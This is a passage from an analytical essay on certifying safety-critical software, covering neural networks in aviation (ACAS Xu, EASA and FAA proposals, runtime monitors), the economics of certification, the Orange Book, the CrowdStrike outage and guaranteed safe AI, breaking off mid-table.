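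ORR said the ultimate test of the reforms would be the cost per unit, and that no clear trend would appear until Network Rail had completed several projects under the new arrangements. Network Rail is now preparing for digital schemes that will enter service between 2029 and 2034, so it will be years before anyone can fairly judge whether four suppliers can bring the price of digital signalling down to £190,000.

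## Machine learning before the aviation, nuclear and railway regulators

People wrote the interlockings, the reactor shutdown programs and the train protection on line 14, so an inspector could ask them what any line of code was for. An inspector cannot do this with a neural network. For example, a network might use pictures from a camera in an aircraft's nose to estimate how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the runway's centre line. Engineers collect thousands of pictures and label each with the true distance. A training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its answers come close to the labels. The National Academies class this as supervised learning. The engineers choose the pictures, the size of the network and the training method, but nobody chooses the weights, which may number in the millions.

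### Where the older standards stop working

In 2019 the American engineering standards body SAE International and the European aviation standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI. One of its first products, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analyzes why the existing standards cannot be relied on for AI. The committee's later slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarize the problem. Present standards assume that engineers work from requirements, that people design software for other people to read, and that the code traces back to what the system must do. A trained network violates the second and third assumptions and fits the first poorly.

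Under DO-178C, a reviewer can trace each piece of critical code back to a requirement, but the individual weights of a neural network have no such requirements. A company could write one for each weight, for example that weight 7,431 shall equal −0.238. Every trace would then be complete, but the reviewer could not use the traces to judge whether the network can find a runway.

A neural network's program can easily satisfy the coverage rules, but this shows almost nothing about whether the network's answers are correct. A simple network's program is mostly a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. Its main decision, whether a result is negative, has only one condition, so even the level A rule requires only that tests make it come out both ways. A single picture will usually do that and run every statement. The tester then has full coverage but has checked the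 answer for only one picture. The number of possible grey pictures of only 100 by 100 dots, with 256 shades per dot, has more than 24,000 digits.

The specification is a harder problem. Nobody can write a rule that says which patterns of pixels are a runway, so the labelled pictures serve as part of the specification. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced it. If none of the pictures shows snow, a requirement is missing, but no blank row in a table reveals the gap, as one would have at Darlington. The network may misjudge a snowy runway even though its program and computer are working as designed. The National Academies point to a road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, that covers this sort of failure, in which a system works as intended but meets a situation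 beyond its abilities.

The network is also awkward to repair. To fix the snow problem, engineers would add snowy pictures and retrain it, which may change every weight and therefore its answers on dry runways. Partitioning can isolate the network from other programs, but it cannot confine a change to one part of the network's behaviour.

These difficulties come from the network's weights. The ordinary code that runs the network can go through DO-178C like any other program.

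### ACAS Xu, a network with a full specification

Collision avoidance for drones is about as favourable a case for a neural network as regulators will see. ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose standards, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

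The system does not have to contain a neural network. Its designers calculate a large table in advance. For each combination of distance, direction, speeds and a few other quantities, the table lists scores for five pieces of advice: carry on, turn gently left, turn gently right, turn sharply left or turn sharply right. The computer looks up the situation and gives the advice with the best score.

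An early version of the table took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an avionics computer. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores. Each has 300 neurons, units that add up weighted inputs and output zero if the total is negative. Together the networks have about 600,000 weights and take up less than three megabytes.

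The specification here is complete, because anyone can check the networks against every entry in the table. Their behavior between entries is less obvious. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about such networks for whole ranges of inputs.

For example, suppose a two-neuron network outputs max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 5), and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 3 when x is between 0 and 10. When x is at most 2, both neurons give zero, so the output is zero. Between 2 and 5, only the first neuron is active, so the output is x − 2, which is at most 3. Above 5, both are active and the output is always 3. These three cases cover every value of x in the range, including those nobody tested. A network with 300 neurons could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), so Reluplex splits the problem into cases only where it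 has to.

Katz's group proved that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the networks never advise carrying on when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also proved several similar rules. The program found a counterexample to one rule they tested and ran out of time on another.

Each of these rules concerns a single piece of advice, while a collision follows from a whole series. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran worked backwards from collisions to see whether the networks could steer an aircraft into one. They made assumptions favourable to the networks, namely perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once, and an intruder that flew straight on, and still found encounters that ended in a collision. The networks were an early prototype, so this is little evidence about any finished product, but it does show a limit of the proofs. Every proved rule was true,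 yet together the rules did not ensure that the aircraft would miss each other, which was what people wanted.

A French group that included Airbus engineers had already proposed a design that keeps part of the original table as a backup and uses it wherever the network might not match the table closely enough. This works only because a trusted table exists, and there is no table of correct answers for camera images.

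### What the regulators have proposed

As of October 2026, the main proposals for certifying learned components are drafts, plans or discussion papers. The FAA's roadmap, a plan first released in August 2024, states that the industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI, so designers must develop their own methods and agree on them with the FAA for each project. It also states that this uncertainty discourages companies from bringing products to market. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA intended to involve itself directly in projects that use AI and to ask applicants to disclose that use early.

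The FAA's roadmap distinguishes learned AI from learning AI. A learned network is fixed before approval, so the version on the aircraft is the one the regulator examined. A learning network keeps changing in service, so after a month it may no longer be the version the regulator approved. The FAA wants separate methods for the two and wants to start with low-risk uses. It also tells designers to treat AI as an algorithm and never as a colleague, because a pilot who thinks of it as a human copilot will misjudge how it fails, and because the designer has to remain responsible for it.

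The joint committee's standard, ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, is the closest equivalent to DO-178C for neural networks. The draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Engineers set system-level requirements for the constituent's performance and data quality, and the number of objectives they must meet depends on how serious a failure would be. The draft treats a trained model as software that either qualifies or does not.

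The first issue covers only supervised learning with networks that stay fixed in service. A company cannot use it if the safety assessment requires anything stricter than level C. The committee describes this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology.

The limit happens to fall close to the point where testing becomes impractical. Level C normally corresponds to major failures, which have a target rate of one in 100,000 hours. About 300,000 failure-free hours of testing would support that target with 95 per cent confidence, and a few dozen test rigs running day and night could complete these in a year. Level B would take 30 million hours and level A three billion. DO-178C does not require this calculation and the slides do not include it, but it may explain why the committee could be fairly relaxed about level C. Up to that level, a company can partly compensate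 for not understanding a network by testing it extensively, provided that the tests resemble real flying.

The draft's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee hoped at the time to publish the standard in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Examples showing companies how to apply the standard are due in mid-2027, as is a study of what reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would require. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, which the committee is studying separately.

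Europe is the furthest along with rules. EASA classifies AI by how much it does without a person. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting sensor recordings for later study |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Showing the pilot where the runway probably is |
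| 2 | Decides or acts by itself under human oversight | Steering the approach while the pilot watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a cargo drone that nobody is supervising |

These levels are separate from DO-178C's assurance levels. A wrong level 1 display could still be very dangerous if the pilot relied on it in fog. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

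In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07). They respond to the European Union's AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 but applies to aircraft largely through aviation's own rules. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at levels 1 and 2, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. The proposal is deliberately general, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second one in 2026 would incorporate the framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation.

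EASA expects the first decisions in 2027, according to its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026). It plans to consult on the remaining areas, such as aerodromes, in the last quarter of 2026, with rules to follow in 2028. Meanwhile, EASA has published a third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance rather than a rule. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed on 12 August, and this issue too is still a proposal.

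The nuclear regulators have gone less far. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on developing AI systems for nuclear uses. They set no requirements in it, but ask developers to consider how serious the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much freedom it has to act, and to apply established safety engineering to the system around it. This is sensible, but the paper does not specify what evidence an operator would need to present to use a neural network in a shutdown system. Few American operators are likely to propose one after spending decades arguing about ordinary digital controllers.

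In railways, machine learning is of interest mainly as a replacement for the driver's eyesight. Interlockings and train protection already work with conventional software, so there is little reason to put a neural network in them. But a driverless train on an open line has to detect a fallen tree or a person on the track, a task suited to cameras and neural networks. The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022 to 2024, sought to define a safety case for such a system on a regional train. It produced no new approval rule. Paris avoided the problem on line 14 by installing platform doors, which keep people off the track so that the train doesn't need to detect them.

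### Guarding a component that nobody trusts

Bloomfield and Rushby think that much of the effort to assure neural networks takes the wrong approach. This "trustworthiness" approach tries to make the learned component itself good enough through careful training, testing and internal guardrails. Their own "dependability" approach assumes that the component will sometimes be wrong and puts something simpler around it. They argue that where testing is not enough, assessors need a thorough understanding of how the system works inside, which nobody has for a neural network.

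A runtime monitor is a simpler component that watches the complex one and overrides it when it leaves a safe range. ASTM has had a standard for such monitors in unmanned aircraft since 2017. A reactor protection system works in much the same way, checking a few readings rather than modelling the core in detail. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls the safe range a viability domain and compares monitoring it to judging an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate.

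Suppose the runway network steers an aircraft after touchdown, and the wheels must stay within 17 metres of the centre line. A monitor tracks the aircraft's position by satellite navigation and can hand the steering to a conventional program. If the aircraft is drifting away from the line at 2 metres per second, it moves 2 metres in the one second the monitor takes to react, and another 3 metres in the three seconds the conventional program takes to bring the drift steadily to zero. The monitor must therefore start the handover by the time the aircraft is 12 metres off the line.

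This design is attractive because the company can certify the monitor and the conventional steering by the old methods, even if nobody understands how the network works. But much depends on how accurate the monitor's data is. If the satellite position can be 3 metres out, the monitor has to act at 9 metres to be safe. If it can be 10 metres out, the monitor has to act at 2, and it will interrupt landings that were going well. Engineers would then be tempted to relax the limit, which would remove the protection.

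If satellite navigation isn't good enough, the monitor could use its own camera and network, but the safety argument then starts to become circular, because it relies on one network to check another. Suppose the steering network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such mistake in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous mistake gets through once in ten million hours, which meets the limit for a failure classed as hazardous. But fog and low sun are hard for any camera, so the two can fail together. If the monitor misses one in ten of the steering network's actual mistakes, a dangerous mistake gets through once in 10,000 hours, which is a thousand times worse and not good enough even for level C. Sizewell B had the same problem with its two protection systems, even though one of them was hard-wired.

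Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it is hard to build guards for vehicles, and for many other systems, without using machine learning for perception, so they conclude that both approaches are needed. They propose layers of guards. The first may contain a neural network, a simpler or different guard monitors it, and engineers build and check the bottom guard conventionally. They also suggest using different kinds of sensors and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined pieces. These measures should all help, but each layer needs its own argument that it will not fail along with the one above it.

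A monitor needs a safe fallback as much as it needs accurate information. A reactor can shut down and a train can brake. A landing aircraft can often climb away and try again, but not if it is short of fuel. An override can also be dangerous itself. MCAS on the 737 MAX, though not a monitor, acted automatically on false sensor data.

So the design works best where a few simple, independent measurements define safety and where stopping is safe. A reactor, most of a railway and some functions of an aircraft meet both conditions. Hardly any of what a general-purpose chatbot does meets them, since there is no simple measurement of whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful.

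Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) extend the criticism to the safety frameworks of AI companies and governments. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its surroundings to making the final safety case. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the software against its requirements, and they trace the accidents to earlier mistakes in setting the safety requirements, as with MCAS. Yet AI developers mostly concentrate on the model's behaviour. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so it can hardly analyse the hazards. None of the frameworks they examined mentioned guards or layers of defence. They found only what they call weak forms of assurance, such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, followed by adjustments to the same model. They make only a partial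 exception for guaranteed safe AI, which by their count covers three of the eight steps.

The aviation record is good evidence that accidents start in the requirements, but it comes from software that its developers could read. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that learned systems are difficult to verify, so a network could well cause the first accidents in which software fails to meet its requirements, a kind that aviation has avoided. This possibility strengthens their case for guards, and it also makes it reasonable for developers to spend so much effort on the model.

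### The case for assuring the network directly

Supporters of direct assurance can start from the gap that Bloomfield and Rushby concede. If a guard relies on a network for perception, somebody has to establish how well that network performs, and calling the whole category untrustworthy doesn't help. EASA adds that some uses of AI reduce risks that conventional methods cannot. A warning of an occupied runway that works 95 per cent of the time may be much better than none, provided pilots don't come to rely on it. The FAA rightly made a similar argument for cheap electronic instruments.

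EASA calls the direct approach learning assurance. Reviewers examine how engineers chose and labelled the data, how they trained the model, and how it performs on data not used in training. In a two-year project for EASA, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to show whether a model's performance carries over to new cases, whether the data are complete and representative, and whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the output.

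Statistical testing can bound a network's error rate, within limits. If a network gets three million independent test pictures right, we can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than about one picture in a million. At ten pictures a second, an hour of flight has 36,000 pictures, so the network might still make a mistake about every 28 hours. To show with the same confidence that it makes no more than one mistake in 100,000 hours, testers would need nearly 11 billion independent pictures without an error. One bad picture need not matter if the system averages over several seconds, but successive pictures of the same snowy runway are nearly identical, so the network may well get all of them wrong together. For the same reason, a million pictures from a hundred landings provide much less evidence than a million independent pictures.

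Some researchers are working above level C, the joint standard's limit. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a system two steps higher, at level A. It uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives. Under this approach, a company must argue that the defined behaviour is what people want, that the system behaves as defined, and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm. The paper states each premise of the safety argument separately so that a reviewer can look for weak ones.

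This suits a network better than tracing code does, because no premise has to mention individual weights. It is also close to the four tasks that Bloomfield and Rushby set for any critical system, so the two camps differ less than their names suggest. But even a clear argument needs evidence for each premise, and at level A one premise has to be that the network almost never misjudges a runway. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviewed the methods available for checking such systems and found that people are still unsure how to certify them with confidence.

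For now, the direct approach is most convincing at level C and below, and for networks like those of ACAS Xu, which can be checked against a written specification. Neither approach yet works for a level A camera system that has to find the runway with no simpler instrument to check it against. An applicant who proposed one in October 2026 would have to persuade the regulator from first principles.

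## What the cases share and where they differ

Six of the seven cases can show how certified software fares in a market. The machine learning case cannot yet, because an applicant with a camera system for landing has no earlier product to copy.

| Case | Who compelled purchase | Size of the function | Evidence on cost | Suppliers | Speed of change | Did the methods spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
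| Airliner flight software | Aviation regulators | About 132,000 lines (A340 flight controls) | Estimates, many from vendors | Few | Slow | Throughout aviation, but proof only in places |
| Small-aircraft instruments | The FAA, for factory-built aircraft only | One small display | Rough figures from one manufacturer | Several, with newcomers since 2016 | Fast for aviation | No; uncertified products moved into certified aircraft |
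| Reactor shutdown, Canada and Britain | Nuclear regulators, through the licence | About 26,000 lines (Darlington) and 100,000 (Sizewell B) | Interviews about Darlington | Separate developers for each plant | Very slow | Into Darlington's second version |
| American reactor protection | The NRC, but owners could keep old equipment | A whole protection system | One project's total | Few, and falling | Very slow | No; industrial products and certificates moved in |
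| Paris line 14 | The operator, RATP | About 86,000 lines | Mostly suppliers' claims | Two that used B | Slow | To many metros, seldom beyond railways |
| British interlockings | Network Rail, through its approval process | Signals and points in one area | The regulator's study of prices and entry costs | Two dominant | Slow | Some use of formal checking tools |
| Machine learning | Nobody yet | About 600,000 weights (ACAS Xu prototype) | None | Too early to say | Retraining may change every weight | Too early to say |

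Legal power was a poor guide to what buyers did. The NRC could forbid unapproved software in a protection system, and American reactor owners mostly kept their analogue equipment. RATP had only its power as a customer, but it got proved train-control software. The outcome depended on whether a company could carry on without the certified product. An airline cannot fly with unapproved flight controls, and Matra could not supply line 14 without using B, but a reactor owner could go on repairing its analogue equipment.

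The certified programs also had narrow purposes. Even the program at Sizewell B, which critics thought was far too large, was meant to decide when to shut down a reactor.

Most rows have few suppliers, even where spending is high. ORR put Network Rail's spending on signalling at about £1 billion a year in 2019–2024, which is fifty times the cost of adapting a foreign interlocking for Britain. But a newcomer has to recover its costs from its own share of that spending, which may be tiny.

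The cost column has the weakest evidence because nobody has published what the same program cost with and without certification, so the model below uses invented numbers.

### Fixed cost, volume and change

Suppose a company sells an ordinary controller and a certified version of it. The company pays once to certify the original design and again each time it changes the software. To cover these costs, it must charge a premium for the certified version of at least

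premium per unit = F/N + nR/N

where F is the cost of the first certification, N the number of certified units it sells, n the number of later changes, and R the cost of re-approving each one.

In this example the ordinary controller costs $5,000. The first certification costs $10 million, each re-approval costs $1 million, and the product stays on sale for five years.

| Market | Units sold | Changes | First certification, per unit | Re-approvals, per unit | Premium |
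|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, few changes | 1,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Small, monthly changes | 1,000 | 60 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Large, few changes | 100,000 | 2 | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| Large, monthly changes | 100,000 | 60 | $100 | $600 | $700 |

If the small market consists of airlines, which must buy the certified version, they will complain about paying $17,000 for a $5,000 controller, but they will pay it because an aircraft that cannot fly earns nothing. The product then survives with only a thousand sales.

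The large market is 100,000 factories, which can buy either version. Each factory thinks certification is worth an extra $500. If they all bought the certified version, the premium would be only $120 and everyone would be better off. But the maker can't count on that, and at $500 a unit it needs 24,000 sales, nearly a quarter of the market, to recover its $12 million. A cautious company may therefore never start.

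With monthly changes, certification costs rise to $70 million. To cover this, the maker would need 140,000 sales at $500 each, but the market has only 100,000 buyers.

The maker could save up its changes and release one update every two and a half years. That keeps the premium down, but customers may wait that long for an improvement that users of the ordinary version get within a month. When software changes often, the certified version therefore ends up either more expensive or more out of date.

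Compulsion also fails if the buyer can delay buying. If an owner can keep an old controller running for $8,000 over the five years, then under a ban on uncertified replacements the owner will repair it rather than buy a certified one for $17,000.

Engineers and companies in the six cases found ways to lower the premium. Suppliers of ready-certified operating systems raise N by selling to many aircraft programmes, and Alstom and Siemens raise it by reusing their B models in another city. Partitioning lowers R by limiting what a company must retest. The Darlington engineers also lowered R by using ranges for constants, and RATP lowered it by rerunning old proofs.

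The formula gives only the lowest price that covers the supplier's costs. A customer that cannot easily switch suppliers, as with British interlockings, may pay much more.

### The Orange Book, where only a lower grade was compulsory

American computer security is a test of the model, because the government certified products at several grades but set one of the lower grades as the requirement for its agencies' purchases. The Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. It dealt with secrecy on shared computers, where one user might be cleared to see top-secret files and another might not. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a panel of experts advising the Air Force estimated in 1972 that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year.

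The grades ran from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, users could control who read their files, and the system recorded what people did. From B1 upwards, the system also labelled information by its classification and enforced the labels, for example by stopping a program that handled top-secret data from writing to a file that someone with a lower clearance could read. A1 required a formal proof about the design.

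The centre that ran the scheme expected customers to want the labels and suppliers to work up to the higher grades. Its staff called B1 "training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a security consultancy. In 1990 Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security system for lack of customers. It had begun the project in 1981, and by the time outsiders were testing the system, much of the market had moved from shared computers to workstations.

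The government did create demand at C2. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner counts 24 completed evaluations across all grades in the eight years to 1991 and 52 in the next seven. Of these 76, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only 15 at B2 or above, some of them repeat evaluations of the same product.

This roughly fits the model. The same government agency evaluated products from the same industry against the same book, and suppliers concentrated on the grade that customers had to buy. The government said it needed something better, but few orders followed.

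But C2 was also close to what many commercial systems already did, so it would probably have sold better than A1 even without any rule. Lipner considers it an open question whether suppliers would have added the C2 features anyway.

The higher grades had a usability problem that a lower price would not have solved. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried strict labels in a military email system, the result was almost unusable. Designers could make exceptions for trusted programs, but the exceptions undermined the mathematical model behind the labels. Even if A1 had been compulsory, agencies might have ended up with a secure system that their staff could hardly use.

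Suppliers could not predict the cost of an evaluation either, so they had to commit themselves before they knew F in the model. An early draft of the Orange Book had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe files, as an example of C2. In 1984 RACF received only C1, reportedly because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. Evaluators also demanded extensive design documents for C2 and B1, although the Orange Book required little at those grades. Suppliers hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, and programmers did not work from them.

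Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and, as a manager at Digital, decided to cancel the company's high-security system. In judging that demand was too small, he is partly defending that decision, although the evaluation counts come from the government's own list.

The rule got more products certified, but it is much less clear that it made computers secure. From the late 1990s, researchers who looked for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. In 2014, the US scheme that had succeeded the Orange Book concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. By then, an updated SCOMP was the only product from the high grades still on sale. A legal requirement can keep certificates in demand even when they achieve little, so the survival of certified software in aviation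 does not by itself show that certification makes aircraft safe.

### Does certification explain aviation's record?

John Downer, a science and technology studies scholar at the University of Bristol, argues in *Rational Accidents* that formal assessment cannot explain why airliners are so safe. He thinks undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous analysis because tests and models never reproduce the world exactly.

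*What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* gives a short version of the argument. To establish that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers must understand whatever might happen to it in 10,000 hours. To claim 100,000 hours, they must also understand events that are ten times rarer. Each further step adds odder combinations of weather, wear and inputs, and makes it more likely that they have missed one that matters. Well before a billion hours, nobody can be confident that the analysis is complete. Yet the accident record implies that critical systems on airliners fail only about once in a billion hours, so something besides the analysis must have contributed to their reliability.

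Downer credits experience. For decades, aircraft manufacturers kept much the same basic design and often turned down new materials and technologies that looked better on paper. They investigated crashes and close calls to find what the tests had missed, and were willing to accept blame. Regulators could encourage these practices but not fully enforce them, because they depended on judgement. For example, nobody can define exactly when a change to an aircraft stops being a "light modification".

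Regulators depend on manufacturers' judgement in other ways too. In *Watching the Watchmaker*, Downer (2009) notes that the FAA delegates much of the work of certifying a new aircraft to its manufacturer. He attributes this to limits on what any regulator can know about an advanced technology. If he is right, the FAA is partly deciding whether to trust the manufacturer's engineers when it certifies an aircraft.

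His argument has an awkward consequence for other industries. If 11,300 A320-family aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates about 34 million hours in that time, while Darlington's four reactors accumulate about 35,000. A weakness that appears in the aircraft fleet within a year might take nearly a thousand years to appear at Darlington, so the operator has to rely much more on analysis.

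In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) gave the standards more credit. He pointed out that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, and concluded that DO-178B, then the current standard, seemed to work. He thought its rules were sound and that companies followed them diligently. Rushby wrote before the 737 MAX crashes, but even in those crashes the software met its requirements.

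His best point is that learning from accidents is not really an alternative to the standards, because investigators' findings inform later standards and certifications. An engineer who has never seen a crash still has to follow rules based on earlier ones. A rule may also require more than its wording suggests. For example, because the tests must come from the requirements, engineers can satisfy the level A coverage rule only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code.

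Rushby also doubts that the standards deserve all the credit. Much as Downer does, he points to the similarity of passenger aircraft, the long experience of the few companies that build their systems, and the industry's caution. In his later slides, *Explaining Software Certification*, he writes that certification seems to work for aircraft, trains and nuclear power, and perhaps less well for medical devices, but that it is still unclear how and why it works.

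Stability cannot be the whole explanation either. Rushby says the most significant recent improvement in aircraft safety is a new kind of ground-proximity warning system, which depends on software. It largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, which had caused half of all aviation deaths. Downer could fairly reply that the system adds a warning without changing the aircraft's basic design.

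There is little direct evidence on how assurance levels affect defect rates. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public figures for the defect rate at any level. He cites Andy German, who analysed software for the Lockheed C-130J military transport and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. A large difference would have been surprising, because under DO-178B level A added only one objective to level B. A comparison of levels D and C, which had 28 and 57 objectives, would be more useful.

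Daniels proposed an experiment to compare the defects found by checking software with the effort spent. One team would check an existing open-source program to level D. Another would check the same program to level C, then do the extra work for levels B and A. The experiment would be worth doing, though the teams might differ in skill and the results would not show whether the requirements were safe. It also would not test Downer's explanation, which concerns what happens after an aircraft enters service.

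Researchers could test both explanations by comparing aircraft that went through the same certification but depart from earlier designs by different amounts. If safety comes mostly from formal assessment, a novel aircraft should be about as safe in its first years as an updated old one. If it comes mostly from experience, the novel aircraft should start out less safe and improve.

Crashes are too rare to use for this comparison. Suppose an ordinary airliner has one fatal accident in ten million flights, and a new type is ten times as dangerous. If the new type makes 100,000 flights in its first year, it has about a 90% chance of finishing the year without a fatal accident. Researchers would have to count the software faults that engineers find after aircraft enter service, and those faults would have to be reported in similar ways for old and new designs. Daniels doubted that companies would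 release a service history for software developed under DO-178B, or even that one existed.

Neither explanation fits the 737 MAX well, because it was an update of a long-established design and had also passed the formal assessment. Downer attributes its crashes to avoidable design shortcomings. He says the same of the door plug that came off another MAX in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing, and thinks Boeing's engineering culture has declined. He may be right, but this explanation is hard to refute if every failure counts as evidence of decline.

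Line 14 is modest evidence for formal methods. Its proved software has a clean record, though a very short one by aviation's standards, even though its engineers had no long series of metro crashes to learn from. Downer is probably right that the billion-hour reliability of airliners comes more from accumulated experience than from any calculation. The standards still matter because they are one of the main ways the industry passes that experience on.

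### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Airlines depend on a lot of software that no aviation standard certifies. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers against attack, and millions of Windows machines crashed. Oxford Economics' *CrowdStrike update grounds thousands of flights* (2024) counted more than 10,000 cancelled flights over three days and estimated that 1.4 million passengers were affected. DW's *CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that bank services and several television channels also went down.

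IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported disruption to booking, check-in, baggage and crew scheduling, but none to aircraft systems or air traffic control. The American transport secretary said that the FAA's systems were working (Fortune, 2024). American, United and Delta still asked the FAA to stop their flights (Good Morning America, 2024). Their aircraft were fit to fly, but an airline cannot operate a flight if it cannot assign a crew.

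Certification had kept the passengers safe but had not prevented disruption to their journeys. A failed check-in computer does not hurt anyone on board, so aviation's severity scale ranks ten thousand such failures no higher than a single one.

The outage was a common-cause failure across the airline industry. An airline with a thousand check-in computers can easily keep operating if ten fail, and passengers can usually switch to another airline if one has problems. Neither safeguard helps much when all the computers at several airlines run the same faulty program. OAG's *CrowdStrike Travel Chaos* (2024) found that China's major airlines, which did not use CrowdStrike, cancelled about as many flights as usual. Airlines that did use it recovered at different speeds. Delta was still cancelling about 1,500 flights a day over the weekend, while United and American had returned almost to normal.

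In the model's terms, CrowdStrike's R was close to zero. The company could change its software on millions of computers at once without asking a regulator, so the mistake spread as quickly as any improvement would have. The repair was slower. Reason Foundation's *Airlines should learn from CrowdStrike outage* explains that the company released a corrected version in a little over an hour, but computers stuck in a restart loop could not download it. Staff had to go to nearly every machine, although they could repair some networked computers in groups. Airline mechanics similarly carried data loaders from cockpit to cockpit during the A320 recall.

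Certifying security software the way flight software is certified would create a different danger. Attackers keep finding new methods, and if each update took months to approve, computers would be exposed to them while they waited. A simpler precaution is to send each update to a small share of computers first and check whether they restart. This would not satisfy an aviation regulator, but it would very likely have caught a mistake that crashed Windows machines this visibly.

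## What coexistence implies for verified AI confined to critical uses

Trying an update on a few computers first will show whether they restart, but not how an AI system will behave in a situation that nobody has tried. Guaranteed safe AI, the best-known version of verified AI, is a family of proposals for getting that stronger evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other checkable guarantee, that the AI meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

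### A guarantee for a power grid

An AI controller could, for example, decide when a grid's batteries charge and discharge. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that AI could do such work better than today's operators, who keep spare power stations running because they can't tell how close they are to a blackout. He puts the cost of balancing supply and demand in Britain at more than £3 billion a year.

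A specification for grid stability is fairly easy to write. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* defines grid stability as keeping voltage and frequency within safe limits despite shocks such as the loss of a large power station. Britain's grid runs at about 50 hertz, so one line of the specification might require that the frequency never fall below 49.5 hertz.

The world model describes how the frequency responds to a loss of supply. In an invented and much simplified version, the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz per second for every 1,000 megawatts of missing supply, no sudden loss exceeds 1,500 megawatts, and the batteries respond after one second.

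Suppose the controller always keeps 1,500 megawatts of battery power in reserve. If the largest loss occurs when the frequency is 50 hertz, the frequency falls by 0.15 hertz in the first second. The batteries then replace all the missing power, and the fall stops at 49.85 hertz. Smaller losses lower the frequency less, so the specification holds for every loss in the model. Now suppose the AI proposes to sell some of the stored power, leaving 1,000 megawatts. After the first second the grid would still be 500 megawatts short, and the frequency would fall to 49.5 hertz seven seconds later. The verifier cannot prove this plan is safe, so the operator rejects it.

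Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at its plan, so it doesn't matter that a neural network's weights can't be traced to requirements. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof either, because proofs are easy to check, even though they are hard to find. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

The operator still has to trust the world model. If two power stations supplying 2,500 megawatts fail together, the frequency falls below 49.5 hertz within four seconds, even though the proof is still valid. A similar failure happened in Britain in August 2019, when a wind farm and a gas power station stopped almost together. The reserve could not replace all the power they had been supplying, and about a million customers lost power.

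Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part of the guarantee from weak to strong. The table gives examples from their scales.

| Part | In the grid example | A weak version | A strong version |
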